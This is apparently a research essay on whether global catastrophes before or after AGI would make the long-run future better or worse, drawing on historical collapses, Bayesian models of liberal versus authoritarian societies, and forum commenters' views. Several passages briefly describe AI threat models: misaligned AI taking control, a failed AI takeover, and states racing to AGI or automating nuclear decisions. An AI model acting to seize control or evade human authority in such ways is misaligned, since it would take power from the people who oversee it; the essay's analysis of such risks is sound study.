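Governments may change more than personalities do. Jehn and colleagues report that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. They also discuss the decades from about 536 to 556, when the climate suddenly cooled in a way that researchers compare to a nuclear winter. Societies came through it better when political participation was broad and local groups could make their own decisions. Sharing power can therefore help a society get through a crisis, even though its leaders are tempted to stop sharing it. A larger share of the surviving societies would then be open, but each would be less open than before, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

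### What happened when states collapsed

Most of the disasters discussed so far damaged societies without destroying their governments. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably end many states, and some historians think the end of a powerful state can be good for later generations.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division after the fall of the western Roman Empire made modern science, economic growth and representative government possible. At its height, the empire ruled most of the people in Europe, and no later ruler controlled such a large share of them. Kings, nobles, bishops and self-governing towns had to compete and bargain with one another. A ruler who needed money for a war had to offer something in return, and a thinker or inventor persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory. In China, by contrast,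 new dynasties repeatedly reunited the empire after it collapsed.

On this account, Rome's fall improved the long-run future, but the benefits took more than a thousand years to arrive. That delay would matter little in a future lasting millions of years. The more serious problem is that collapse alone did not produce the benefits, as China's history shows. Europe also had to stay divided. After a modern catastrophe, survivors might form hundreds of small states that stay separate, or one country that escaped the worst damage might conquer the others while they were weak.

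Competition between states could also be more dangerous the next time. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that hostile governments are more likely to race to build advanced AI and to take risks to finish first. A mistake with advanced AI might end civilisation, unlike a mistake with the better ships and steam engines that rivalry may have helped Europeans invent.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse and is one of Jehn's co-authors, argues that many ancient and medieval states were "Goliaths", societies in which some people dominate others by controlling resources and threatening violence. He argues that their collapse was often a relief to the people they had taxed, conscripted or enslaved. Skeletons suggest that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. We hear more about the losses because the people who wrote histories usually belonged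 to the elite.

Kemp expects a modern collapse to go worse than earlier ones. A Roman peasant who stopped paying taxes still knew how to grow food, while most people today depend on distant farms and factories that they could not replace. Desperate leaders of ancient states had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses to use. People in earlier collapses could also often move to a neighbouring region that had escaped, but the whole world now relies on the same trade and technology.

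The type of state that collapses also matters. If the benefits of collapse came from ending an oppressive government, people living under dictators today might gain if they survived, but citizens of a democracy with hospitals and pensions would lose institutions that mostly served them. A new ruler would also have better tools for controlling people than a medieval king, since even a poor country could recover guns, radio and identity papers long before advanced computers.

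### What survivors would remember

OscarD thinks that if it took tens or hundreds of years to reindustrialise, people in places such as Australia and New Zealand would probably still remember democracy as valuable, and might return to it even after a period without it. OscarD is less confident about a recovery that took thousands of years. The German studies suggest that local political habits and prejudices can last for about six centuries, but only among people who stayed in the same towns.

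Memory of the catastrophe could also work against democracy. Survivors might explain the catastrophe inaccurately or unfairly, as medieval Germans did when they blamed Jews for the plague without evidence. Survivors of a nuclear war might blame foreigners, scientists, or the elected governments that had failed to prevent it. They might also learn useful lessons, but MacAskill and OscarD both expect any such benefit to be limited.

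OscarD suggests storing moral and political writings in libraries that could survive a catastrophe. This would be cheap, but a text has less influence than a living tradition. Russians could read Montesquieu in the 18th century, and Catherine the Great admired him, yet serfdom continued for another hundred years.

Beliefs might be easier to preserve than the practices that carry them out. Beckstead points out that successful science depends on knowledge that students learn by working with experienced scientists, and that a large share of the world's innovative science happens in relatively few places. If those places were destroyed, survivors could have the textbooks but be unable to make new discoveries. He adds that social progress might depend on scientific culture and be just as fragile. Running an honest court or handing over power after an election may also have to be learned from people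 with experience.

### How far the past can guide us

None of these historical cases comes close in scale to the worst catastrophes that people now fear. Even the Black Death left more than half of the world's population alive. The nearest parallel is the Americas after 1492, where disease, war and enslavement killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population within about a century. But the survivors could not rebuild in isolation, because Europeans conquered them and imposed their own institutions. This case may suggest that a population weakened by catastrophe is in danger from any power that remains strong.

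Most past disasters were also regional, so unaffected areas could help. Jehn and colleagues describe how imports from Russia averted famine in Europe after Mount Tambora erupted in 1815. In a worldwide famine, few countries would have food to sell, and their governments would be under pressure to keep it.

Beckstead replied to Rust that, even if the Black Death helped peasants, it came too early to show what an equally deadly event would do to modern progress. Rust accepted this and suggested the First World War as a more modern example. It killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and damaged world trade for decades. It also arguably worsened the 1918 influenza and helped to cause the Second World War. Rust argued that crises tend to come in clusters, so survivors might have to cope with several at once.

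The recovery of West Germany and Japan is also somewhat reassuring, since both became stable democracies within a few years of being devastated in the Second World War. But they did so under occupation by richer democracies that wanted them to succeed. The Soviet Union set up a dictatorship in the part of Germany it occupied. After a global catastrophe, there might be no democracy able and willing to help.

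With so little direct evidence, people who have thought about the question give very different answers. On an internet forum, one person asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully. In how many would humanity end up with worse values than before, and in how many with better ones? The answers included these:

| Worse | Similar | Better |
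|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 69 | 30 | 1 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 45 | not used | 55 |

The person who gave equal numbers admitted to having almost no idea. Another respondent gave no figures but expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died, though they worried that some norms might collapse for good. In a reading group that one commenter described, optimists argued that survivors would start with much better moral ideas than people had in 1000 BC. Pessimists replied that a severe enough collapse would destroy literacy and education, so history would almost have to start again.

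These are guesses by a handful of people, and their range is more informative than their average. They are also not estimates of expected value, because the question covered how many worlds would be better or worse but not by how much. The person who asked it gave democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as examples of good values, a list that leaves out the treatment of animals.

Denkenberger, a commenter replying to OscarD, pointed out that even a temporary decline in values could do permanent harm if people developed AGI before it ended. A faster recovery could therefore leave more of the harm in place when AGI arrives. Suppose a war makes people more hostile to outsiders, and half of the extra hostility fades every 50 years. If the war delays AGI by only 20 years, about 76% of the extra hostility will remain when AGI arrives, and many of the people in charge will have lived through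 the war. If the delay is 300 years, less than 2% will remain, though people will also have had more time to forget democracy. Institutions may not fade so smoothly, since a ruling class that benefits from forced labour will try to preserve it, as eastern Europe's landlords did for centuries.

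## Setbacks after AGI: what the catastrophe tells us about the society it hits

A catastrophe after AGI would hit a society that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check how democratic it is or how its people treat strangers. In his December 2025 essay, MacAskill argued that we can still infer something from the setback itself, because a society that suffers one after AGI is more likely to be liberal than authoritarian, and therefore unusually good. Preventing the setback would then have a positive trajectory impact even if today's world is quite ordinary.

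MacAskill makes this argument in two sentences and doesn't explain why liberal societies would suffer more setbacks. The most likely reason is in another part of the essay, which compares a world of several powerful states with one where a single coalition controls the leading AI system. If several states have AGI, there are more actors who can start a global war or an arms race in biological weapons. A single dominant power has no equal to fight and can get rid of dangerous technologies it no longer needs.

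A setback after AGI could be evidence that the society it hit was free, if free societies are more prone to setbacks. Similarly, a doctor who hears only that a patient fell off a mountain can guess that the patient was fitter than average, because unfit people rarely climb mountains.

### Bayes's rule with two kinds of society

Bayes's rule shows how much the evidence should change our minds:

P(liberal | setback) = P(liberal) × P(setback | liberal) / P(setback)

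Suppose a society that survives AGI is equally likely to be liberal or authoritarian. A liberal society's future is worth 0.5, where 1 is the best feasible future, and an authoritarian society's future is worth 0.1. The liberal society has a 20% chance of a setback and the authoritarian one has a 5% chance. The overall chance of a setback is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. A society hit by a setback therefore has a 0.10 / 0.125 = 80% chance of being liberal, and its future has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the average society.

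If the rebuilt society is equally likely to be of either kind, its expected value is 0.30, and preventing the setback gains 0.12. The gain is smaller if the rebuilt society tends to resemble the old one. For example, the gain would be 0.072 if survivors restored 40% of the old society's advantage. It would be zero if the technology itself pushed every society with AGI towards the same politics.

The inference works even if liberal societies are rare. They may well be, since MacAskill thinks very rapid growth in AI capabilities would probably concentrate power. If only 20% of societies are liberal, half of the societies that suffer setbacks are liberal. The expected value of a society hit by a setback is then 0.30, compared with an average of 0.18 across all societies.

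The argument is useful mainly to people acting before AGI, such as a foundation deciding whether to save money to prevent later disasters, since people living after AGI would already know what kind of society they had.

### Societies that are divided and quarrelsome

Some societies might suffer setbacks because they are badly run. Suppose there is a third kind of society, in which hostile powers constantly threaten one another and nobody has much freedom.

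| Society | Share of all societies | Value of its future | Chance of a setback | Share of societies hit by setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 40% | 0.5 | 20% | 37% |
| Authoritarian | 30% | 0.1 | 5% | 7% |
| Divided | 30% | 0.1 | 40% | 56% |

The overall chance of a setback is now 0.08 + 0.015 + 0.12 = 0.215. The expected value of a society hit by a setback is about 0.25, while the average over all societies is 0.26. The sign of the difference has changed, so preventing a setback would on average save a slightly worse society than the one that would replace it.

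The sign depends on whether setbacks mainly reveal freedom or dysfunction. In this example, it changes when the divided society's chance of a setback passes 35%. At that point the two bad kinds of society have an average chance of 20%, the same as the liberal one. More generally, if V is the value of a society's future and q is its chance of a setback:

expected V given a setback − average V = Cov(V, q) / average q

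Cov(V, q) is the covariance of V and q, which is positive if better societies tend to have more setbacks and negative if they tend to have fewer. It is 0.015 in the example with two kinds of society, and dividing it by 0.125 gives the gain of 0.12.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay reached much the same condition with a different argument. A setback exposes humanity to the risk of permanent dictatorship again, but it also gives people already living under one a chance to escape. The commenter thought the added risk would outweigh the chance of escape only if setbacks were more likely in societies that had not yet become permanent dictatorships.

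Trammell gave an example in which the threat of a catastrophe is evidence that a society is dysfunctional. Human violence may keep declining until people live in peace, or some anger may always remain and keep causing world wars. Anyone who prevents a nuclear war is more likely to be saving the violent kind of world. But an asteroid would hit peaceful and violent worlds equally often, so deflecting one saves an average world.

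In the comments on Trammell's post, one reader objected that nuclear wars can also start by accident, and that an accidental war is little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that much of the work to prevent nuclear war also reduces accidents, so that work might not differ much from deflecting asteroids. Another reader doubted that one leader's decision to start a war is strong evidence of how people will behave in the long run, because behaviour depends heavily on circumstances.

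The kind of society we save also depends on where prevention works. A private foundation might operate freely in a liberal society but be banned in an authoritarian one. If it prevents 20% of setbacks in liberal societies but only 10% in the other two kinds, the societies it saves have an expected value of about 0.32, well above the average of 0.26. Trammell observed that persuading people to care about more kinds of beings has a similar advantage. It reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it also makes people kinder, so the worlds it saves tend to be good.

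### How a setback could happen after AGI

The setback chances in these examples are invented, and some people would say the real ones are close to zero. On their view, few civilisations would collapse and start again, because a well-behaved superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would soon end wars and pandemics, and a badly behaved one would take control or kill everyone.

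MacAskill replies that protective AI systems may spread slowly. Governments might take decades to trust any system enough to let it overrule them, and they might never do so. In the meantime, several rivals could have superintelligence, and AI might make biological weapons cheaper before anyone had built good defences.

He illustrated the pace for 80,000 Hours by imagining a century of technological progress squeezed into ten years. If that had started in 1925, the Hiroshima bomb would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the crisis, thought that leaders with only 24 hours to decide would probably have acted much more aggressively.

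Pandemics and nuclear war are the most familiar routes to a setback. An engineered virus would probably miss some remote islanders and submarine crews, so even a very deadly one is more likely to cause a collapse than extinction. A nuclear war after AGI could be worse than one today if an arms race had enlarged the world's arsenals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how such a race could lead to war by tempting states to automate nuclear decisions and making them unsure who was stronger. A government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to attack early.

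MacAskill also describes a failed AI takeover, in which people defeat the AI systems but lose their power grids or suffer nuclear attacks. His most speculative scenario involves no single disaster. After some frightening close calls, a popular movement bans advanced AI while birth rates continue to fall. By 2400 a few hundred million people are left, and they can no longer make advanced computer chips. Simon, the commenter who distinguished chance from uncertainty, doubted this scenario because groups that kept having children would gradually replace those that didn't.

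A few safe years would not prove that the danger had passed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people might prevent catastrophic misuse of AGI for some time and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge change.

Another commenter thought MacAskill's illustrative 10% chance of a setback after AGI was too high. Robots don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of almost every profession. A pandemic would cause a setback only if it came before robots could do most physical work. After that, it could kill billions of people without stopping the mines, factories and power stations.

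This seems right about pandemics, but a war can destroy chip factories and power stations as easily as it kills people. MacAskill notes that components in surviving equipment would decay, and that some solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power. By the time survivors could run a data centre again, the old machines might all have stopped working. The commenter replied that people would try very hard to save their superintelligent systems, which could run on the remaining hardware and advise them for a couple of decades while they learned to make more hardware.

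That plan works only if some data centres and their power supplies survive. A global war could easily destroy them in the first years after AGI, when there might be few, but probably not once companies had built them all over the world. Self-sufficient settlements in space would make a complete collapse even less likely, though they could take decades to build. The risk is therefore probably highest soon after AGI, and war is a more likely cause of a full setback than people who mainly fear pandemics assume. This weakens MacAskill's inference, because a war is stronger evidence that states were hostile to each other than that their citizens were free.

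### Are free societies more exposed?

MacAskill expects more setbacks in liberal societies, probably because he thinks power is divided among more actors in them. But dividing power doesn't necessarily make people free. People would have no freedom in a world of five rival dictatorships, each with an army of AI systems. A federation of democracies could also protect its citizens' rights while holding a monopoly on the most dangerous weapons. If most setbacks come from wars between rival powers, they may hit worlds of competing dictatorships at least as often as liberal ones.

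Freedom can add some risk. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of an article by Bostrom, describes what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", part of which is that states can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. If technology lets such a group make a deadly virus, a government that reads every message has a better chance of stopping the group than one that respects privacy.

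Some defences don't require surveillance, such as the stockpiles of protective equipment and air-sterilising ultraviolet lights that MacAskill and Trammell mention. Authoritarian governments can also create the danger themselves. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat.

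A single authoritarian power might be less stable than MacAskill's comparison suggests. Simon argued that rulers treat their people well partly because they fear foreign enemies. Rulers without such enemies might exploit people more and provoke an uprising. Another commenter pointed out that one country's attempt to gain permanent control could cause the catastrophe that this control was meant to prevent. Leaders of other nuclear states might attack first to keep their own power, even if they expected the new order to be kind, and the setback would then happen while the world was still divided.

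Established democracies have almost never fought each other, which gives some reason to expect fewer wars among liberal states. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that writers who worry about the far future underestimate liberal institutions' record of getting societies through crises that people expected to be ruinous.

That argument is a problem for MacAskill's inference. If liberal societies are good because they notice and correct their mistakes, they should also be good at avoiding disasters. The more this ability explains why they are good, the less likely they are to suffer more setbacks than other societies. His inference is strongest if liberal societies are good for reasons that don't make them safer, such as their respect for privacy.

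### Are free societies better after AGI?

It is fairly easy to say why democracy is better than dictatorship today, but harder to say what would make a society with trillions of AI systems good. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good one would look like. Goldstein and Salib are more confident, and defend liberalism as the best approach to the far future. They consider whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after advanced AI and space settlement.

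MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to prefer societies with widely shared power. They think that only a small range of possible futures would achieve most of the value available, and that humanity is most likely to reach one through bargaining between groups with different values. For example, one group might give up distant galaxies if others agree to preserve nature on Earth. If only a few people hold power, the bargaining is less likely to include anyone with the right values. But a surprising number of people who read a draft of their essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

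Bargaining is also dangerous because groups can make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst kind of threat. If a bad outcome counts only as much as an equally large good one, this lowers the value of the future by about two percentage points. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, the future as a whole becomes worse than nothing. A single ruler would have fewer rivals to threaten, so a free society would keep its advantage only if it could prevent threats.

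Even a free and peaceful society might achieve little of the value it could. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. It could still lose most of its potential value by staying small when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. A free society might also treat conscious AI systems as property, or ban some experience that turns out to be extremely valuable, and its citizens might be content and never notice what they were losing.

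They illustrate the problem with a model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future is worth about 0.03, because one low score makes the whole product low. Suppose political freedom is one of the five. A liberal society scores 0.9 on it, an authoritarian one scores 0.1, and both score 0.5 on everything else. The liberal future is worth 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.056, and the authoritarian one about 0.006.

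With the setback chances from the first example, the society that a setback hits is worth about 0.046, almost 50% more than the average of 0.031. This still supports the direction of MacAskill's argument, but saving that society gains only about 0.015 on a scale where a perfect future is worth 1. The gain would be larger if freedom also helped people discover their other mistakes. If it raised each of the liberal society's other scores from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of that society's future would roughly double, to about 0.117.

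### Does surviving AGI show competence?

Surviving AGI is some evidence that a society is careful, but a later setback can be stronger evidence that it is careless. Suppose half of all societies are careful and have a 5% chance of destroying themselves with AGI, while the other half are careless and have a 40% chance. Among the survivors, 61% are careful. If careful survivors then have a 10% chance of a setback and careless ones have a 40% chance, only 28% of the societies that suffer setbacks are careful, compared with half of all societies before AGI.

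A society could also survive because AI systems turned out to be easy to control, in which case its survival wouldn't be evidence of its competence. It might then even face more danger from its own people. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely. A would-be dictator has less reason to fear AI systems that reliably do what they are told.

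Having survived AGI gives the saved society no special advantage in the trajectory comparison, because Vr covers only rebuilt societies that avoid existential catastrophe, and these must have survived AGI too. In the example, a rebuilt society that had survived AGI would have a 61% chance of being careful, compared with 28% for the society it replaced.

### The same inference before AGI

One commenter applied MacAskill's argument to setbacks before AGI. Many global catastrophes are less likely under a world government, so if one happens, society was probably freer and less centralised than it could have been. The commenter expected the future to go better if society was more liberal when AGI arrived. On this view, the present society would be worth preserving even if the survivors of a catastrophe were certain to get through the next attempt to develop AGI.

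However, the comment's final claim, that preventing catastrophes before AGI plausibly moves probability from liberal civilisations to illiberal ones, seems to be the wrong way round. Suppose there are 800 possible histories, 400 liberal and 400 authoritarian. With the same setback chances as before, catastrophes hit 80 of the liberal societies and 20 of the authoritarian ones. If half of those 100 societies are liberal after they rebuild, the world reaches AGI as a liberal society in 320 + 50 = 370 histories. Preventing all the catastrophes raises that number to 400, which moves probability towards liberal civilisations.

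The commenter may have swapped the two directions. The sentence could also be a warning about the methods of prevention, although the rest of the comment doesn't mention them. Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation from very dangerous technologies would require much stronger policing and global governance. If more than 30 of the 400 liberal societies became authoritarian in the effort to prevent catastrophes, fewer liberal societies would reach AGI than if nobody had tried. Vaccines and air filters would carry much less of this risk than mass surveillance.

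We would learn little about society from the fact that a nuclear war happened next year, because we already know roughly how democratic the world is. The commenter's argument applies better to a catastrophe several decades away, if AGI takes that long to arrive, because by then the world could have become much freer or much more centralised.

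## Arguments that a setback could improve the long-run future

Beckstead and MacAskill both expect a catastrophe to make the long-run future worse, but also mention ways it could help. Survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology, or have more time to mature before they develop AGI. Benefits like these could exist even if today's society is better than average, so we have to weigh them against any loss from regression to the mean.

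### Would survivors be more careful?

Leaders who have never seen a nuclear war can treat the danger as remote. After a war that killed most of humanity, nearly every survivor would have lost family and friends. Survivors might agree to ban nuclear weapons, inspect laboratories and go slowly with any new technology that could kill on the same scale.

Survivors' greater care would mainly reduce p2, the chance that they or their descendants later suffer an existential catastrophe. Suppose p2 would otherwise be 20%, the same as the saved society's risk, and greater care cuts it to 15%. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe then rises from 80% to 85%, so the rebuilt society's future would have to be about 6% worse than the saved society's to cancel the benefit.

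In his GiveWell post, Beckstead replied that people learn narrow lessons from disasters. Biosecurity campaigners often mention the 1918 influenza pandemic, but it did much less to make people careful about nuclear weapons. MacAskill thinks the lessons are limited even for the same kind of disaster. In 2025 he judged that the world was not much better prepared for another pandemic than before COVID-19, and in some ways was worse prepared, because pandemics had become more politicised and confidence in vaccines seemed to have fallen.

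COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, so it is a weak guide to how people would behave after losing most of humanity. Earlier epidemics also seem to have helped some countries respond to it. MacAskill wrote in December 2025 that he didn't think the 1918 influenza had prepared us for COVID-19. A reader replied that the response was probably better than it would have been without past pandemics, citing the speed of vaccine development.

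Comparisons between countries partly support the idea that a disaster can leave a society better prepared for the next one. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found that countries with experience of SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003, did better against COVID-19. South Korea had an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015. According to *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, its government learned from this to test widely and trace infected people quickly. The same study notes that the United States did badly despite its experience of SARS and MERS. But the country had only a handful of cases of either disease, so most Americans had little to learn from.

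Summers, Harwood and colleagues compared the 1918 influenza with COVID-19 and concluded that rapid scientific advances, including vaccines, were critical in reducing the harm from COVID-19, so memory was not the only thing that helped. Survivors of a collapse might remember the danger but lack the laboratories they would need to respond to it.

Memories of a disaster also fade. Laura Spinney, who wrote a history of the 1918 influenza, told a World Economic Forum podcast (2020) that people have an "extraordinary ability to forget pandemics" and then panic when the next one comes. She also argued that the influenza helped create public health systems, so a disaster can leave useful institutions behind even after most people have stopped thinking about it. Survivors who took centuries to recover would probably need such institutions to pass on the warning.

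Soeren Mindermann, a reader of Beckstead's post, thought some disasters would teach broader lessons than the 1918 influenza did. Many future catastrophes could be failures of global coordination, which the influenza was not. If a disaster happened because governments couldn't reach an agreement, survivors might become better at reaching agreements in general. Beckstead replied that failures to coordinate had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but those wars didn't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

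Brian Tomasik's essay on catastrophes and compromise for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives examples for and against the idea that one catastrophe helps prevent another. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another war like it. But the First World War did not prevent the Second, and Tomasik thinks the Second would not have happened without the First. In general, he expects a small harm to lead to similar harms more often than it protects people against a larger one.

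Beckstead's point about narrow lessons could favour the optimists if a country started a nuclear war because it feared a rival's AI. The survivors would have learned about the same danger their descendants will face. They might conclude that countries should never race to build AI, or that their own side should have finished sooner. OscarD expects warnings to have only a small effect, and thinks the effect could be harmful if countries became more suspicious of one another. A modest fall in risk still seems plausible, especially if recovery takes decades instead of centuries.

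### More time before AGI

A catastrophe might set technology back further than moral and political progress. Society would then be more mature when it developed AGI than it would have been otherwise. For example, if a war delays AGI by 300 years but sets moral and political progress back by only 100, people will have had 200 more years of that progress when AGI arrives. They will have had 100 fewer if the war sets that progress back by 400 years.

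The optimistic case relies on survivors keeping most of their moral ideas. The optimists in the discussion under *odds of recovering values after collapse*, the forum question about 100 collapsed worlds, expected that they would. But a society that avoids collapse also starts with today's ideas, so the rebuilt society has an advantage only if it gets more time to improve before AGI makes its values hard to change.

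Beckstead doubted that the extra time would be worth much, because it is hard to know decades before a technology arrives what preparation it will require or what other people will fail to do. Someone in 1900 who wanted to make today's AI systems safe could have done very little, even with more than a century to prepare. He expected much of the preparation to become easier as the technology came closer, and thought the character of the people and institutions in charge would matter more than an early start.

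Mindermann replied that extra time could improve those people and institutions. In the best case, which he called fairly optimistic, survivors might make as much social progress over another few hundred years as people made over the last few hundred. He added that anyone who expects society to be unready for AI might even see a catastrophe as the only way to gain enough time.

Beckstead accepted that a catastrophe might give people and institutions longer to improve. But he saw no clear reason to expect it to slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage whatever has driven both. His best guess was that civilisation was on course to be reasonably well prepared, so a major disruption could increase the risk by more than it could reduce it. A reader who thinks the present world is badly prepared could accept the rest of his argument and reach the opposite conclusion.

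Another problem with the optimistic case is that even if technology falls further than values at first, it may catch up before society has gained much from the delay. Survivors can copy machines from old books and wreckage, but moral and political change is harder to copy, as the persistence of Russian serfdom showed.

Societies don't reliably improve over time, as the decline of democracy since 2005 shows. The argument works best if recovery is slow and people remain fairly free and peaceful while they are poor. That combination is possible, particularly in countries that escape the worst damage, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

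### Knowing that somebody has built AGI before

Survivors of a setback that follows AGI might handle the technology better because they would know it can be built, which nobody knew the first time. Matt Putz, commenting on MacAskill's December 2025 essay, expected it to be obvious very early in the recovery that the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI. He thought this knowledge would radically change how people governed the technology and would plausibly make the problem easier, even if historians never recovered the technical details of alignment.

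Governments in the rebuilt society could start preparing for AGI while their computers were still primitive. They could agree on inspections before any company had invested a fortune in AI or any army depended on it. The first time, people who wanted such rules had to persuade others that AGI was possible.

The same knowledge could make a race more likely, because a government that knows AGI is possible and has read what it could do has a strong reason to get it first. Putz also pointed out that old records might lead investors to fund AI earlier and might help the economy grow faster. He thought fast growth could make people less inclined to see politics as a fight over fixed resources, but could also be dangerous because AI progress was already frighteningly quick. Faster growth would also leave less of the extra time that the previous argument relies on.

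The effect of a setback depends heavily on which knowledge survives. One commenter warned that the worst case would be losing knowledge of alignment while keeping the instructions for building powerful AI. This could easily happen if the most important algorithms would fit in a small book, as another commenter thought, and much of the practical skill in alignment would die with a few researchers, as MacAskill expects. But the first commenter also wondered whether keeping the instructions might be better, because people can do more useful safety work when they have capable systems to study.

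A third commenter suggested that survivors could also design better institutions, because they could see how earlier attempts had failed and would be free of the incentives that keep bad institutions in place. For example, MacAskill complains that most democracies still let voters name only one candidate, although researchers have known for decades about methods that represent people's wishes better. He thinks such rules are hard to change because any change shifts the balance of power. The founders of a new state could choose a better method before any party had learned to win under the old one.

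But some survivors would also hold power. A commander who controls the last grain store would have as much reason to oppose fair elections as any established party, and could do more to stop them. People founding new institutions may fix a technical fault that nobody defends, such as a poor voting rule, but they are less likely to give up their own power.

### Escape from a bad regime

A setback might destroy a dictatorship that would otherwise have lasted for millions of years. Whether setbacks help depends on which societies they strike. In the earlier example, a liberal society's future is worth 0.5 and an authoritarian one's is worth 0.1. If the rebuilt society is equally likely to be of either kind, its future is worth 0.3 on average. A setback then adds 0.2 on average if it strikes the authoritarian society and subtracts 0.2 if it strikes the liberal one.

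On these figures, setbacks improve the future on average only if more than half of the societies they strike are authoritarian. In general, they do so only if the rebuilt society is more likely to be free than the original one. In the earlier example with these two kinds of society, only 20% of the societies struck were authoritarian, so setbacks did much more harm than good.

The survivors must also develop AGI again. If doing so carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, the average value after a setback falls from 0.3 to 0.24. The people under the dictatorship still gain 0.14, but the liberal society loses 0.26. Setbacks would then improve the future only if more than 65% of the societies they struck were authoritarian.

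The argument also faces a dilemma. A regime secure enough to last for millions of years would probably survive a war or pandemic too. If a setback could destroy a regime, its people might eventually have removed it without losing their technology. A setback would help most in the short period when a government is about to make its power permanent. Even then, the rulers may have the best shelters and emerge with the strongest army.

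Whether a setback before AGI would improve the future depends on who would otherwise have developed AGI. Someone who is nearly sure that a dictator will build it first, and then rule the world with it, has reason to think a setback would improve the future, while someone who expects a democracy to build it first has reason to think a setback would make the future worse. A few countries and companies could determine who builds it first, so the fact that most people now live in autocracies doesn't settle the question.

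### What if modern progress does harm?

Beckstead also considered the objection that what we call progress is harmful. Modern civilisation has damaged the environment, promoted inequality, wiped out traditional cultures and greatly increased the number of animals kept in bad conditions. If a catastrophe ended all this, the future might be better.

He replied that civilisation's progress had done far more good than harm, and that people could correct many of its problems while doing much less damage than a catastrophe would. The first claim is disputable if animals matter a lot morally. The second is a good reason to prefer reform, but it doesn't show whether the rebuilt society would be better.

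Even so, a few centuries without factory farms would make little difference to the long run if survivors then rebuilt them. The argument supports a positive long-run effect only if the rebuilt society industrialises differently.

A civilisation that recovered from a setback could develop better values than ours. In the discussion under *odds of recovering values after collapse*, one participant saw no reason to think that our history was better than the alternatives. If empires with other moral traditions had dominated the world, people might have become more egalitarian about wealth much earlier, or more of them might have become vegetarian for moral reasons.

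After a nuclear winter, though, meat eaters would probably be more likely to survive because of where they live. The countries with the best prospects include Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, which are among the world's major exporters of beef or lamb. India, which has more vegetarians than any other country, would be in much greater danger of famine. Many survivors would come from cultures strongly attached to meat, although they might learn to eat less of it while grain was scarce.

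### Compromise, arms races and suffering

Tomasik judges a catastrophe mainly by how it would affect compromise between groups with different values. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he describes a race in which countries build whatever AGI they can get to work to take over the world first. The winner might do little to protect powerless beings, including computer processes that could suffer. He guesses that the future after such a race might be 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than if people developed AGI slowly and cooperatively.

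He expects catastrophes to make war more likely, and war to make such a race more likely. Governments at war spend heavily on new technology, accept greater risks and find it harder to trust their rivals. Nuclear weapons spread in this way. The United States employed more than 130,000 people to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, India developed its own weapons after conflict with China, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war with India in 1971.

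This mechanism is strongest for disasters that leave industry standing, because survivors who can't make computer chips can't race to build AGI, even if they are hostile to each other. After a full setback, their hostility would have to last until the technology returned to affect such a race. A smaller war that destroyed a few cities but left the data centres running could therefore do more damage in this way than a much deadlier war.

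Tomasik also looked for benefits of a setback. The First World War made people more inclined to imagine terrible futures, and a later catastrophe might make survivors think harder about how to prevent them. A world with less oil and metal left might be more democratic, since some political scientists think rich deposits encourage authoritarian government. Others think authoritarian governments simply extract their resources faster, and some studies find that resources help a country.

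Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that survivors who eventually settled space would have to be more peaceful than we are, because endless fighting would have stopped them from getting there. Tomasik replied that strict rulers can also stop people from fighting, as can strong loyalty within a group that cares little about outsiders. He thought the present world was remarkably humane compared with the past and with other possibilities, so disrupting it might well do more harm than good.

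People with suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing suffering. Pure negative utilitarians count nothing else, so they would regard a universe with nobody in it as better than one with any suffering. When Tomasik wrote the essay in 2013, he thought that even they might have reason to prevent catastrophes, because conflict among the survivors could increase suffering in the far future. In July 2015 he added a note saying that he had become less hopeful about this, because some catastrophes, such as attacks with engineered diseases, had a significant chance of killing everyone, leaving nobody to spread suffering into space.

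In a 2008 survey that Tomasik quotes, the median respondent gave an engineered pandemic a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people and a 2% chance of causing extinction. For nuclear war, the estimates were 10% and 1%. Taken at face value, they imply that extinction would result from one in five engineered pandemics that kill more than a billion people, and from one in ten nuclear wars that do.

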